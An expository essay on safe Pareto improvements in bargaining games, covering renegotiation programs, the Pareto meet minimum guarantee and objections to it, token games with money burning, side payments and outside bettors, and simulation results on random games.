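In the Scheduling Game, suppose one player's default program always picks slot 1, the other's always picks slot 2, and both renegotiation functions replace any failure to meet with slot 3. Each renegotiation program finds that the defaults would pick different slots and the replacements match, so both pick slot 3 and each player gets 1 instead of 0. The renegotiation programs can't get stuck simulating each other because the second step runs only the default programs, which DiGiovanni and colleagues assume always finish.

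If both players use the same renegotiation function, renegotiation is an SPI. Whatever the default programs are, both players do at least as well as in the default outcome. The programs must be able to read each other, and the players must be unable to go back on what their programs do. Delegates don't have to play isomorphic games alike, because the programs compute the default outcome instead of reproducing it in a copy of the game.

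The replacement outcome can itself be a conflict. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50 per cent of the influence, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but when these prove incompatible, both agents try to seize control and the second doesn't trigger the device. They avoid the worst outcome without either of them conceding anything.

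### Would each player choose it alone?

A player might still refuse an SPI for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this concern by comparing a player's original program with a renegotiation program that has the original as its default. The comparison has three cases.

If the other player's program doesn't renegotiate, the new program acts as the old one would have. If both programs renegotiate but propose different replacements, both fall back on their defaults. In either case the player gets the same payoff as before, provided the other side doesn't respond more harshly to the renegotiation program than to its default. If the replacements match, the player does at least as well as before. The renegotiation program is therefore never worse against any opponent the player considers possible, so the player doesn't need to know how likely each opponent is. DiGiovanni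 and colleagues add that players who expect the same payoff whether or not they renegotiate will choose to renegotiate.

The proviso is DiGiovanni and colleagues' no-punishment assumption, which requires that when two programs don't end up renegotiating, each responds to the other as it would to the other's default. They find it implausible that anyone would treat a renegotiation program differently from its default when both behave the same way towards them.

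But a program can do this by accident, as their own example shows. Player 2's program gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1". If player 1 puts that instruction inside a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches, so player 2's program names slot 2 and player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. The beliefs that caused the clash, taken literally, therefore violate the assumption. The assumption would hold if player 2's program gave way to any program certain to name slot 1 against it, however that program was written. It therefore rules out programs that match text carelessly as well as spiteful ones.

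### Which improvement?

By this result, each player will want some renegotiation program, but they may want different replacements. If they propose different ones, they are back at the default. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

In the ten-unit game, suppose both players have demanded 6, and each program can propose (6, 4), (5, 5) or (4, 6) as the replacement. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will propose either (6, 4) or (5, 5), player 1 does better on average by proposing (6, 4) whenever the probability that player 2 proposes it too is above 5/11. So player 1 may hold out for 6 even while thinking that player 2 is more likely to propose an even split. If player 2 also holds out for 6, by proposing (4, 6), the replacements don't match and both players get nothing, so they can disagree about the replacement just as they did about the demands.

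A seemingly neutral rule, such as a lottery, may not resolve incompatible demands, because the parties can disagree about its terms. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) describes two parties who would rather hold a lottery for a territory than fight over it. The stronger party might accept only a lottery that reflects each side's chance of winning the war, and the weaker party only a fair coin toss. The parties may then fight, even though both would prefer either lottery to war.

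Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggested that a player could accept whatever improvement the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. This avoids a clash over improvements, but it lets the other side choose the one it likes best. DiGiovanni and colleagues look for something a player can accept without conceding so much.

### The Pareto meet minimum

Their answer starts from the worst that can happen to a player in an efficient outcome. Let E be the set of efficient outcomes. The Pareto meet minimum, or PMM, is the pair of payoffs

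(the lowest u₁ in E, the lowest u₂ in E).

The PMM's two payoffs usually come from different outcomes. In the ten-unit game, player 1's worst efficient outcome is (4, 6) and player 2's is (6, 4), so the PMM is (4, 4). In the Scheduling Game, the PMM is (1, 1), which is what slot 3 provides. The PMM is usually inefficient, because it gives each player only what they would get from the efficient outcome the other player likes best.

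Macé and colleagues explain its appeal with a game called Costly War. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, can divide a territory worth 100 any way they like, but if they fail to agree, they fight and each ends up with −50. The efficient outcomes run from (100, 0) to (0, 100), so the PMM is (0, 0). Each country commits to a bargaining strategy without seeing the other's. Aliceland may think Bobbesia will probably concede, but only if Aliceland commits to fighting unless it gets everything. Aliceland then makes that commitment, and if Bobbesia believes the same about Aliceland, it does too and they go to war.

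Suppose each country can also propose a replacement for war, which takes effect only if both propose the same one. Both bargain as they would have without this option. If the replacement is (0, 0), a successful negotiation ends as before, and a failed one leaves each country 50 better off than war would. Neither country gets more from a failed negotiation than from giving up the whole territory, so the replacement doesn't reward either for refusing to agree. With a replacement of (50, 50), however, Bobbesia could refuse every offer below 50 and lose nothing.

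The example assumes that the replacement leaves the bargaining unchanged. Macé and colleagues note that a weaker assumption is enough. Aliceland can agree to the replacement on the condition that Bobbesia bargains no differently because of it. This works as long as Aliceland expects that, if Bobbesia doesn't comply, it will bargain as it would have without the proposal.

### Accepting a set of outcomes

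Even if neither player objects to the PMM, each may hope for more, so their proposals may fail to match. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of replacements. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule, the selection function, picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome in the overlap improves on. If they don't overlap, the default stands.

Accepting a set of outcomes lets a player try for the best one without depending on it. After incompatible demands in the ten-unit game, player 1 can accept (6, 4) and everything that is no better for either player, including (5, 4) and (4, 4). Player 2 can do the same with (4, 6). The only improvement in both sets is then (4, 4), so each player gets 4 instead of nothing. But if player 2 also accepts (6, 4), the selection function picks it, and player 1 gets 6 despite having been willing to accept less.

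DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players have no conflicting interests in the choice of selection function, because they can get any result under any function by adjusting their sets, in the simplest case by accepting only one outcome. The players still have to use the same function, just as they have to use the same programming language.

### Why the sets have to depend on the other program

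Adding the PMM to a set can hurt. In Costly War, suppose that after a clash the only outcome in both sets is a lottery that gives Aliceland the whole territory with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to war. The lottery is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 to Aliceland and −20 to Bobbesia, and both prefer it to certain war. If both sets also contain (0, 0), the selection function may pick that instead, in which case Aliceland loses 40. Against a different Bobbesia, whose set would otherwise share no outcome with Aliceland's, adding (0, 0) gains Aliceland 50.

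Aliceland would like to add it in one case and not in the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues make this possible by letting each program's set depend on how the other program chooses its own. To the set it would otherwise have used, each program adds outcomes chosen with an eye to the result the players would otherwise have reached. Let a be that result. Player i adds every outcome in which

- player i gets at least the larger of their PMM payoff and their payoff in a;
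- the other player gets exactly the larger of their own PMM payoff and their payoff in a.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call these outcomes player i's Pareto meet projection of a. If the result would have been war, Aliceland adds all outcomes from (0, 0) to (100, 0), and Bobbesia adds those from (0, 0) to (0, 100). The only outcome both add is (0, 0). If the result would have been the lottery, Aliceland adds the outcomes from (40, 0) to (100, 0), and Bobbesia adds those from (40, 0) to (40, 60). The only outcome both add is then (40, 0), which leaves Bobbesia 20 better off and Aliceland no worse off.

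In general, nothing in a player's projection is worse for that player than a. If the other program accepts none of the projection, the result stays the same. If it accepts some, the new result is at least as good for both players, provided the selection function meets a condition. DiGiovanni and colleagues require that, if the players add only outcomes that are at least as good for both as the current choice, the new choice must also be at least as good for both. For example, suppose the sets have both the lottery and (30, 10) in common, and the function picks the lottery. The condition prevents the addition of (40, 0) from making the function switch to (30, 10), which would leave Aliceland 10 worse off.

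A player who adds more than the projection takes a risk. Suppose Bobbesia would have accepted (100, 0) rather than fight. If Aliceland also accepts (50, 50), Bobbesia has a reason to drop (100, 0) from its set and hold out for half. Adding only the projection gives Bobbesia no such reason, because Bobbesia's payoff is the same in every outcome it contains. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players are certain the other side won't punish them for adding their projections. Under this assumption, the other program may respond by accepting more of the added outcomes, but it may not otherwise change its set.

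### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose that, under these assumptions, a subjective equilibrium gives at least one player less than their PMM payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if both players add their projections, the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs and give each player at least their PMM payoff. The argument extends to more than two players.

The theorem shows only that players don't lose by adding their projections, so the guarantee also requires them to accept more outcomes whenever this doesn't hurt them. Aliceland could instead add only (100, 0), which can't hurt it either. If Aliceland did this and Bobbesia added only (0, 100), the sets might still have no outcome in common, and there would be war. DiGiovanni and colleagues think it reasonable that an otherwise indifferent player will add the whole projection. Players usually have a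 positive reason to add it too. If Aliceland sees even a small chance that Bobbesia will accept (0, 0) and nothing better for Aliceland, adding (0, 0) raises its expected payoff.

The economist Matthew Rabin reached the same bound in 1994 for players who talk before a game. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, he showed that players in bargaining problems get at least their PMM payoffs if they know each other's strategies, apart from any randomisation. The guarantee fails without that knowledge. In 2000 Vasco Santos found similar results for players who take turns making announcements. The new theorem guarantees these payoffs to players who may be mistaken about each other, but it requires that their programs can read each other and that their beliefs rule out punishment.

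In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness. It also guarantees the PMM if everyone uses it. But according to Macé and colleagues, he didn't prove that each agent would choose to use it.

### Why the bound can't be raised

Macé and colleagues describe another set of beliefs that could keep the countries from replacing (0, 0), which wastes the whole territory, with an efficient division. Suppose Aliceland is almost certain that Bobbesia will propose (100, 0) as the replacement for war. Bobbesia might do so if it bargains aggressively, expects this to succeed in most cases, and thinks that in the remaining cases Aliceland will have proposed (100, 0) and will accept nothing else. Aliceland's best choice is then to propose (100, 0) too, and it has no reason to accept anything that gives Bobbesia more than 0. If Bobbesia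 is likewise almost certain that Aliceland will propose (0, 100), neither will offer the other anything above the PMM.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that repeated renegotiation need not solve this, even if every round has to make both players strictly better off. If each player expects the other to offer more in every round and to end by offering almost everything, each does best to concede as little as possible and wait. In Costly War with ten rounds of renegotiation and a concession of 0.1 per round, for example, both countries gain every time but end with only 1 each. For any number of rounds and any margin above the PMM, however small, some beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions leave the players within that margin. Subject to some technical conditions, this holds in any game where at most one player can get their best possible payoff.

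So the PMM is the most that the assumptions can guarantee, but players with more moderate expectations may well agree on an efficient replacement. For example, if both players accept an even split and the selection function favours it, they will get it, whatever else their sets contain.

### What the bound is worth in demand games

How much the guarantee adds depends on how bad breakdown is and how far apart the efficient divisions are. We calculated the values below from the definition, with 10 units to divide.

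| Game | Efficient divisions | Breakdown | PMM | Gain after a clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any demand from 0 to 10, harmless breakdown | (0, 10) to (10, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | none |
| Any demand from 0 to 10, costly breakdown | (0, 10) to (10, 0) | −5, −5 | 0, 0 | 5 each |
| Ten-unit game, with lotteries allowed | (4, 6) to (6, 4) | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 4 each |

In the plain Nash demand game, the theorem doesn't guarantee players more than they get from breakdown. An efficient division can leave a player with nothing, and breakdown is no worse than that. Two players who both demand all 10 units therefore already get their PMM payoffs when bargaining breaks down.

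When breakdown costs each player 5, the game is Costly War with every payoff divided by ten. By the theorem, the players can then avoid the damage of a failed negotiation, though not the loss of the 10 units. Avoiding that damage may matter most in practice, because the worst conflicts cost far more than the thing in dispute. Macé and colleagues mention mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, programs that guarantee the PMM avoid annihilation.

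The ten-unit game looks even better, but only because nobody may demand more than 6. If the cap were 8, the PMM would be (2, 2). The guarantee is highest when a player would lose least by conceding. Even without renegotiation, a player in the ten-unit game can secure 4 units by demanding 4. Renegotiation lets a player demand 6 and still be sure of 4, if the other player's program also guarantees the PMM.

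In the fully mixed equilibrium, with demands unchanged, replacing each clash with (4, 4) raises each player's expected payoff from 4 to about 4.37. The token scheme that replaced each clash with (5, 5) raised it to about 4.47, but the players had to agree on (5, 5) first. The (4, 4) fallback also depends on binding programs in a way that an even split doesn't, because a player who expects the other to demand 4 would gain by demanding 6.

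### Finnveden's objection

The weakest assumption is that nobody will punish a player for adding the projection. DiGiovanni credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with an objection to it. A program with the projection offers the fallback to every opponent whose program uses conditional sets, however aggressively that opponent renegotiates, so the opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively.

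A numerical version of Costly War, constructed here, shows how this could happen. Suppose the countries' first demands were incompatible, and Bobbesia is choosing which replacements to accept. Bobbesia assigns probability 0.6 to Aliceland's program being flexible, meaning that it will accept 10 of the 100 if Bobbesia's program never accepts less than 90, and will otherwise insist on an even split. It assigns probability 0.4 to Aliceland's program always insisting on an even split. Bobbesia can't hold out for 90 against the flexible program and accept an even split with the other, because the flexible program accepts 10 only from an opponent that would never accept less than 90 from anyone.

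If Bobbesia accepts an even split, it gets 50 for sure. If it insists on 90 and failure means war, it expects 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 50 = 34, so it accepts the even split. But if Aliceland offers (0, 0) as a fallback, Bobbesia expects 0.6 × 90 = 54 from insisting on 90, more than it gets from the even split. Bobbesia therefore does best to insist on 90 when its opponent offers the fallback and to accept an even split otherwise. By making the offer, Aliceland has reduced its own payoff from 50 to either 10 or 0.

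The original argument did not account for this because it held Bobbesia's set fixed. With the set fixed, the projection does not make Bobbesia better off at Aliceland's expense. But the fallback reduces what Bobbesia risks by choosing a tougher set. Although the fallback is no better for Bobbesia than conceding everything, it is much better than war, and the risk of war had kept Bobbesia moderate.

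The proposed fix is for Aliceland's program to offer the fallback only if Bobbesia's program is no tougher on opponents who offer it than it would otherwise have been. In the example, if Bobbesia were tougher on those opponents, it would lose the fallback. Insisting on 90 would then get it only 34 again, so it would accept the even split. The condition resembles participation independence, which requires a player to make the same demands whether or not the other side joins the SPI.

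To apply the condition, Aliceland's program must determine how Bobbesia's program would have responded to a version of Aliceland that made no offer. DiGiovanni lists the ability to verify what another agent would have done as one of the framework's important assumptions. Such verification is easier to imagine for a short program than for a government or a large AI system.

Bobbesia may also insist on 90 from everyone because it expects most opponents to offer the fallback. It still meets the condition, since it treats those who offer the fallback no worse than anyone else. Aliceland can't make Bobbesia more moderate by withholding the fallback, and it does better to offer it if the alternative is war. The repair can therefore restore each player's own reason to offer a fallback, even if the general expectation of fallbacks makes everybody tougher.

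The repair has been proposed but not yet proved. DiGiovanni writes in the 2026 agenda that the algorithm "should be reworked", and that the conditional version seems straightforward but still needs formal confirmation. The 2024 explanation by Macé and colleagues originally called the assumptions about beliefs mild, but a July 2026 revision toned down such statements and described the assumptions as arguably strong. Nobody disputes the proof that the PMM guarantee follows if players are certain that they won't be punished, but Finnveden's objection gives them a reason not to be certain.

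James Faville and Finnveden raise a further difficulty, which DiGiovanni also reports. The case against punishment depends on players setting their demands using detailed information about each other's programs. But players may prefer cruder information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because an opponent could exploit a player who responds to every detail. A player who doesn't use SPIs might then bargain harder against everyone who does. This would also undermine the simpler result about renegotiation programs, which holds only if outsiders treat such a program just as they would treat its default.

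The proofs also assume that the players commit independently. If one player commits first, the other can respond to that commitment, and the first player will choose the commitment with this in mind. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitments, but says this needs a more precise check.

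## Token games, side payments and bets on the outcome

Renegotiation requires programs that can read each other. Altering a delegate's payoffs requires that the other side can verify what the delegate is trying to achieve. A parliament or a company board can usually meet neither requirement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore looked for SPIs based on promises that anybody can check afterwards from what the players did. A court or the threat of a ruined reputation can enforce such promises. The players also don't need delegates, because they can play the modified game themselves.

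### Giving up an action

The simplest promise of this kind is a promise not to do something. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. If one demand is high and the other is medium or high, they can't reach a good agreement. Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in the fine print, and Bob can limit the damage by insisting on a simple contract. Alice does better with loopholes whatever Bob does, so Bob insists on a simple contract. If Alice publicly gives up loopholes, Bob no longer needs to insist, and they can make the same demands over a more useful contract. This raises each player's payoff by exactly 1 in all nine combinations of demands.

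The example's payoffs need a small change. As printed, they leave Bob indifferent between simple and complicated contracts once the loopholes are gone, so dominance doesn't rule out the simple one. If he still insisted on it, Alice would be 1 worse off than by default. The argument works if Bob gains at least slightly from a complicated contract.

The ten-unit game has nothing like the loopholes, so giving up demands helps the players no more than it helped their delegates. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call an SPI simple if every possible new outcome is at least as good for both players as every possible old one. A simple SPI would have to give each player at least 6 of the 10 units, which is impossible.

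Even where such an SPI exists, it may be hard to find. Deciding whether the players can create one by giving up actions is NP-complete, even if only one player gives anything up. Checking a particular proposal is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem that most computer scientists think lies between the easy problems and the NP-complete ones in difficulty.

### Tokens in place of real moves

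In a token game, the players choose the tokens themselves, for instance by writing them on slips of paper and turning the slips over at the same time. As with the delegates' cards, each pair of tokens binds the players to an outcome or a lottery, which they can settle with a public coin toss.

Once the dominated actions are removed, each of the two countries that dispute a sea route either sends its navy or issues an announcement. They get 2 each if both announce and −10 each if both send their navies. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game, they get 3.2 each if both announce and −4 each if both send their navies. If only one sends its navy, that country still gets 5, but the other gets 2. Each payoff v has become 0.6v + 2, so the new game is isomorphic to the old one, and no outcome is worse for either country.

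The countries can achieve this improvement because the full game contains outcomes that they would never reach on their own. If both claim the whole route, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1. A lottery that gives one country the 8 with probability 2/3 and the −1 otherwise is worth 5 to that country and 2 to the other. To produce the payoff of −4, the countries commit to a coin toss between sharing the route and going to war.

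The contract can require a war because the countries are now playing for themselves. If a clash of tokens did not hurt them in reality, they would choose their tokens differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoided this difficulty by having the players reward their delegates separately.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider contracts without lotteries, in which each pair of tokens leads to one definite outcome. The players then receive exactly the promised payoffs, rather than receiving them only on average, but far fewer SPIs are possible.

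### Why an efficient outcome can't move

Suppose a token game turns player i's payoff v into fᵢ(v). For the games to be isomorphic, fᵢ must be a rising straight line:

fᵢ(v) = mᵢv + bᵢ, with mᵢ > 0.

For the token game to be an SPI, fᵢ(v) must be at least v for every payoff v that player i might have received, and the players must be able to bring about every new pair of payoffs.

An efficient pair of payoffs must stay the same, because any change that helps one player hurts the other. Each player's payoff v in that pair is therefore a fixed point, where fᵢ(v) = v. Two different efficient pairs must differ for both players, since otherwise one would be a Pareto improvement on the other. Each player's line then has two fixed points, so it must be the line fᵢ(v) = v. Every payoff therefore stays the same, including those from a clash.

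In the ten-unit game, (4, 6) and (5, 5) are both efficient. For player 1, this means 4m + b = 4 and 5m + b = 5, so m = 1 and b = 0. The same reasoning fixes player 2's line. A clash must therefore still give both players 0, and demands of 4 and 4 must still leave 2 units unclaimed. The argument doesn't depend on the third efficient pair, (6, 4), or on the cap on demands, so it rules out a token SPI of this kind in any demand game where the players might reach two different exact divisions.

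If only one efficient pair survives the removal of dominated actions, whether an SPI is possible depends on where that pair lies in each player's range of surviving payoffs. Suppose a player could get 0, 5 or 10, and 5 is the fixed point. A flatter line through it raises the 0 but lowers the 10, and a steeper one does the reverse, so this player's payoffs can't change without one of them falling. If 10 is the fixed point, a flatter line raises both the 0 and the 5.

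For two players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld turn this into a complete test of whether a token SPI exists. One exists if no surviving outcome is efficient. One also exists if exactly one surviving pair of payoffs is efficient and that pair lies at an end of both players' ranges. If the pair lies at an end of only one player's range, a token SPI exists if that player's other payoffs can be raised slightly without changing the opponent's. In all other cases, the only token SPIs are simple ones. For any number of players, linear programming can answer the question in polynomial time.

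### Remapping a default that players can prove

None of this applies if the players can prove how they would have played, because they can then sign a contract that names a replacement for each default outcome. The replacements don't have to form an isomorphic game. An SPI of this kind exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after dominated actions are removed. In the ten-unit game, the contract could replace every clash with (5, 5), much as DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs can.

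Credible evidence of a default is rare, however. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player known to follow a public figure's choices or the advice in a forthcoming paper. Most players can only say what they would have demanded, and they can say 6 whether or not that is true.

If only one player can prove what they would have done by default, that player can still commit to an action that depends on it. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's game of two robots, player 1 could promise not to steal and to work on whichever project they would otherwise have chosen. Finding such a promise is NP-hard in general, though finding a joint remapping is easy.

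### Burning money

In a paper that builds on this work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld ask what changes if token contracts can also involve money. Their opening example is Chicken with Concede, in which player 2 has another way to give in.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

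Swerving is always better for player 2 than conceding, so player 2 never concedes by default. What remains is ordinary Chicken.

Plain tokens can't improve this game, as the test above shows. A lottery between (8, 0) and (1, 5) can beat both (5, 1) and (3, 3), so (1, 5) is the only efficient pair left. Player 1's payoff of 1 lies between their lowest payoff, −9, and their highest, 5, so none of player 1's payoffs can change. Player 2's payoff of 5 is their highest, so player 2's other payoffs could in principle rise towards it. But player 1 must still get −9 after a crash, and only a real crash gives player 1 so little, so player 2 also stays at −9.

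Player 1 can remove this obstacle by promising to burn money, meaning to destroy some of their own payoff. When the tokens crash, the players hold a lottery, worth −5 to each, in which they really crash with probability 2/3 and otherwise both swerve. Player 1 then burns 4 and ends up at −9 as before, while player 2 gains 4. If player 2's other payoffs also move two sevenths of the way to 5, the game keeps its structure and the contract is an SPI.

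With money burning, a two-player game has an SPI of this type in either of two cases. In the first, no surviving pair of payoffs is efficient. In the second, exactly one surviving pair is efficient, and it gives at least one player their highest surviving payoff, while another surviving pair gives that player less. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if an SPI is possible with money burning but not with plain tokens, only one player can gain from it.

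Player 1 gains nothing from the contract above in any outcome and has to burn money after some crashes. In theory player 1 is no worse off, but in practice even a slight suspicion that player 2 will choose tokens more aggressively than real moves would be a good reason not to sign.

Money burning does nothing for the ten-unit game. The efficient divisions still can't move, and two of them are enough to fix everything else.

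### Paying each other

Payments between the players are much more useful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume players can transfer any amount without loss. A pair of token payoffs is then possible if its total is at most the highest total in the full game, which is 8 in Chicken with Concede. The players can therefore use the following token game.

| | Player 2 picks token dare | Player 2 picks token swerve |
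|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks token dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 picks token swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. In three of the four cells, player 1 really dares, player 2 really concedes, and player 1 pays player 2 out of the resulting 8. The payment is 3 for the cell (5, 3), 5 for (3, 5) and 4 for (4, 4). In the fourth cell, where both choose the token "dare", they hold a lottery worth −2 to each, in which they really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

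The players could also add 1 to every payoff in ordinary Chicken, giving (6, 2), (2, 6), (4, 4) and (−8, −8). A player who expects to dare while the other swerves prefers this version, because it gives them 6 instead of 5. A player who fears a crash prefers the first, so the players still have to agree on which SPI to use.

With payments, the outcomes that can't move are those with the highest total payoff. If none of them survives the removal of dominated actions, an SPI exists. If any survive, an SPI requires that some player receive the same payoff in all of those that survive. That payoff must be the highest or lowest the player could get in the surviving game, but not the only one.

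This can work even if no action is dominated. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Asymmetric Chicken, nobody can concede, and player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 from daring while player 2 swerves. Only that outcome has the highest total payoff, 7, and 6 is player 1's best payoff. The players can therefore move player 1's other payoffs a fifth of the way towards 6 without changing player 2's payoffs. For example, player 1's payoff after a crash rises from −9 to −6.

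The ten-unit game fails the test because (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4) all reach the highest total of 10, and each player's payoff differs across the three. There is no simple SPI with payments either, since the players' best payoffs add up to 12. Payments help when one outcome is worth more in total than the others, because the players can choose it and share the surplus, but every exact division of a fixed sum has the same total.

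### Selling the waste

After a clash of tokens in the ten-unit game, the players could carry out (5, 5) and have 10 units in hand. They can't keep the units, because a clash would then no longer hurt and the tokens would no longer work like the original demands. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players sell these units in advance to an outsider, whom they call an outside bettor. The scheme has three steps:

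1. The players create a security that will pay its holder the highest possible total minus the total the players would have received in the original game.
2. They sell it for a price x and share the proceeds equally.
3. They choose tokens and carry out an outcome with the highest total. They then pay the holder and settle up so that each has exactly the original payoff for those tokens, plus x/2.

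In the ten-unit game, the security pays 10 minus the players' total.

| Payment to the holder | Player 2 picks 4 | Player 2 picks 5 | Player 2 picks 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks 4** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 picks 5** | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| **Player 1 picks 6** | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the fully mixed equilibrium, the players' combined payoff averages 8 units, so the security is worth 2. If they sell it at that price, each gains 1 unit in every cell. Tokens of 4 and 6 then bring them 5 and 7, and a clash brings them 1 each. Each player's expected payoff rises from 4 to 5, so together they can expect 10 units, as much as if they wasted nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this holds in general if the bettor pays the full expected value and forecasts correctly.

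The scheme is an SPI at any price above zero, but the price depends on what the bettor expects. In the equilibrium where one player mixes 4 and 5 and the other mixes 5 and 6, the average total is 9, so the security is worth only 1. A bettor who is sure the players will reach an exact division will pay nothing. If the bettor thinks every surviving outcome is possible and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value, the scheme fails only in games where all surviving outcomes have the same total and no eliminated outcome has a higher one.

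The scheme isn't safe for everyone, because the bettor is taking an ordinary gamble. The players collect a fixed sum first and pay out when things go badly. Only the bettor needs to estimate probabilities. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this is acceptable, because an outsider has no bargaining position to protect by misstating a forecast.

The sale must not change how the players choose their tokens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make three assumptions to ensure this:

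- Apart from agreeing to the token game, the players make no commitments before the sale. Otherwise they could drive up the price by binding themselves to demands that are likely to clash.
- The bettor has no other dealings with the players.
- The players learn nothing about each other from the price. A third party can hold the money and keep the price secret until they have chosen their tokens.

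The second assumption matters a good deal in the ten-unit game. Suppose player 2 is going to pick 5. Player 1 would get 5 by picking 5, but the holder of the security could offer player 1 a bribe of 6 to pick 6. The holder would then collect 10 and keep 4 after paying the bribe, while player 2 would lose 5. The third assumption is needed because player 1 might take a high price as a sign that a well-informed outsider expects a clash, conclude that player 2 will pick 6, and retreat to 4. A careful bettor would also want to be sure that the players haven't secretly settled on (5, 5), because the security would then pay nothing.

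The size of the payments could be a problem in serious conflicts. In Costly War, the territory is worth 100 and a war leaves each country with −50. If the tokens led to war, the countries would divide the territory peacefully but owe the holder 200, twice what the territory is worth. The mathematics assumes that the players can always pay, but few countries would pay this willingly, and no court could easily make them.

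If no outsider will make a forecast, two separate pairs of players can swap their securities. Suppose each pair is playing the ten-unit game. Whenever one pair's tokens clash, the other pair receives 10 units. Nobody has to estimate any probabilities, and each pair gains if the other might waste something.

### How often the schemes work in random games

To compare the schemes, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in all. They drew each payoff independently between 0 and 1. For each game they looked for the SPI that most increased the players' combined expected payoff, treating all surviving outcomes as equally likely. The average gains below count a game without an SPI as zero. The last column covers only games in which the players prefer different SPIs. It gives the average share of a player's maximum gain that the player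 gets under the other player's preferred SPI.

| Scheme | Games with an SPI | Games where both can gain | Average combined gain | Share of own maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 | 14% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 | 10% |
| Plain tokens | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 | 15% |
| Tokens with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 | 14% |
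| Tokens with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 | 9% |
| Delegates with altered payoffs | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 | 46% |
| Delegates with altered payoffs, and payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 | 7% |

Tokens with payments produce an SPI about five times as often as plain tokens, but in 71 per cent of the games where they do, only one player can gain. SPIs that let both players gain are only slightly more common with these tokens than with delegates with payments. The SPIs that payments add to plain tokens also tend to bring small gains. Where an SPI exists, the average gain is about 0.33 for tokens with payments and 0.51 for plain tokens.

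Payments also make the players disagree more often about which SPI to use. They prefer different SPIs in 8.4 per cent of all games with token payments, compared with 3.2 per cent with plain tokens and 0.2 per cent with delegates and no payments. If they settle the disagreement with the Nash bargaining solution, each gets on average 62 per cent of their maximum gain with token payments and 68 per cent with plain tokens. These figures assume that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other. In practice, that value depends on private beliefs about the default, which players may have reason to misstate.

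The results depend on which actions the players are sure to avoid. If they also avoid any action that some random mixture of other actions always beats, every scheme finds SPIs more often. The increase ranges from 11 per cent for tokens with payments to 54 per cent for tokens with money burning.

This is weak evidence about bargaining. When a computer draws every payoff independently, exactly one outcome has the highest total. An SPI with payments then exists if removing the dominated actions removes that outcome, or if that outcome gives one of the players their highest or lowest payoff among the outcomes that remain. In a demand game, every exact division ties for the highest total, and such ties practically never occur by chance.

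Counting SPIs doesn't show how much they improve the outcome. Suppose we change the ten-unit game so that player 1 values 6 units at 6.1. Only one outcome then reaches the highest total, 10.1, and it gives player 1 their best payoff, so an SPI with payments exists. But it can move player 1's payoffs at most 1/21 of the way towards 6.1. After a clash, player 1 gets at most 0.29 instead of 0, and player 2 still gets nothing.

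Researchers who test game-solving algorithms have met a similar problem. In *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues describe programs that generate many kinds of game, and report that the performance of existing algorithms varied surprisingly widely across these games. A comparable test of SPIs would use families of demand games with different caps, breakdown payoffs and degrees of inequality.

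### Payments that each player chooses alone

So far the payments have come from a single contract that both players sign. If each player can pledge payments separately, the results can be much worse. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with another asymmetric version of Chicken.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
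| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. But player 1 can publicly pledge to pay 20 units to player 2 if that happens. Player 1 would then get −19 from that outcome, so going straight is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2's best response is to swerve. Player 1 then gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything, and player 2 gets 0 instead of 2.

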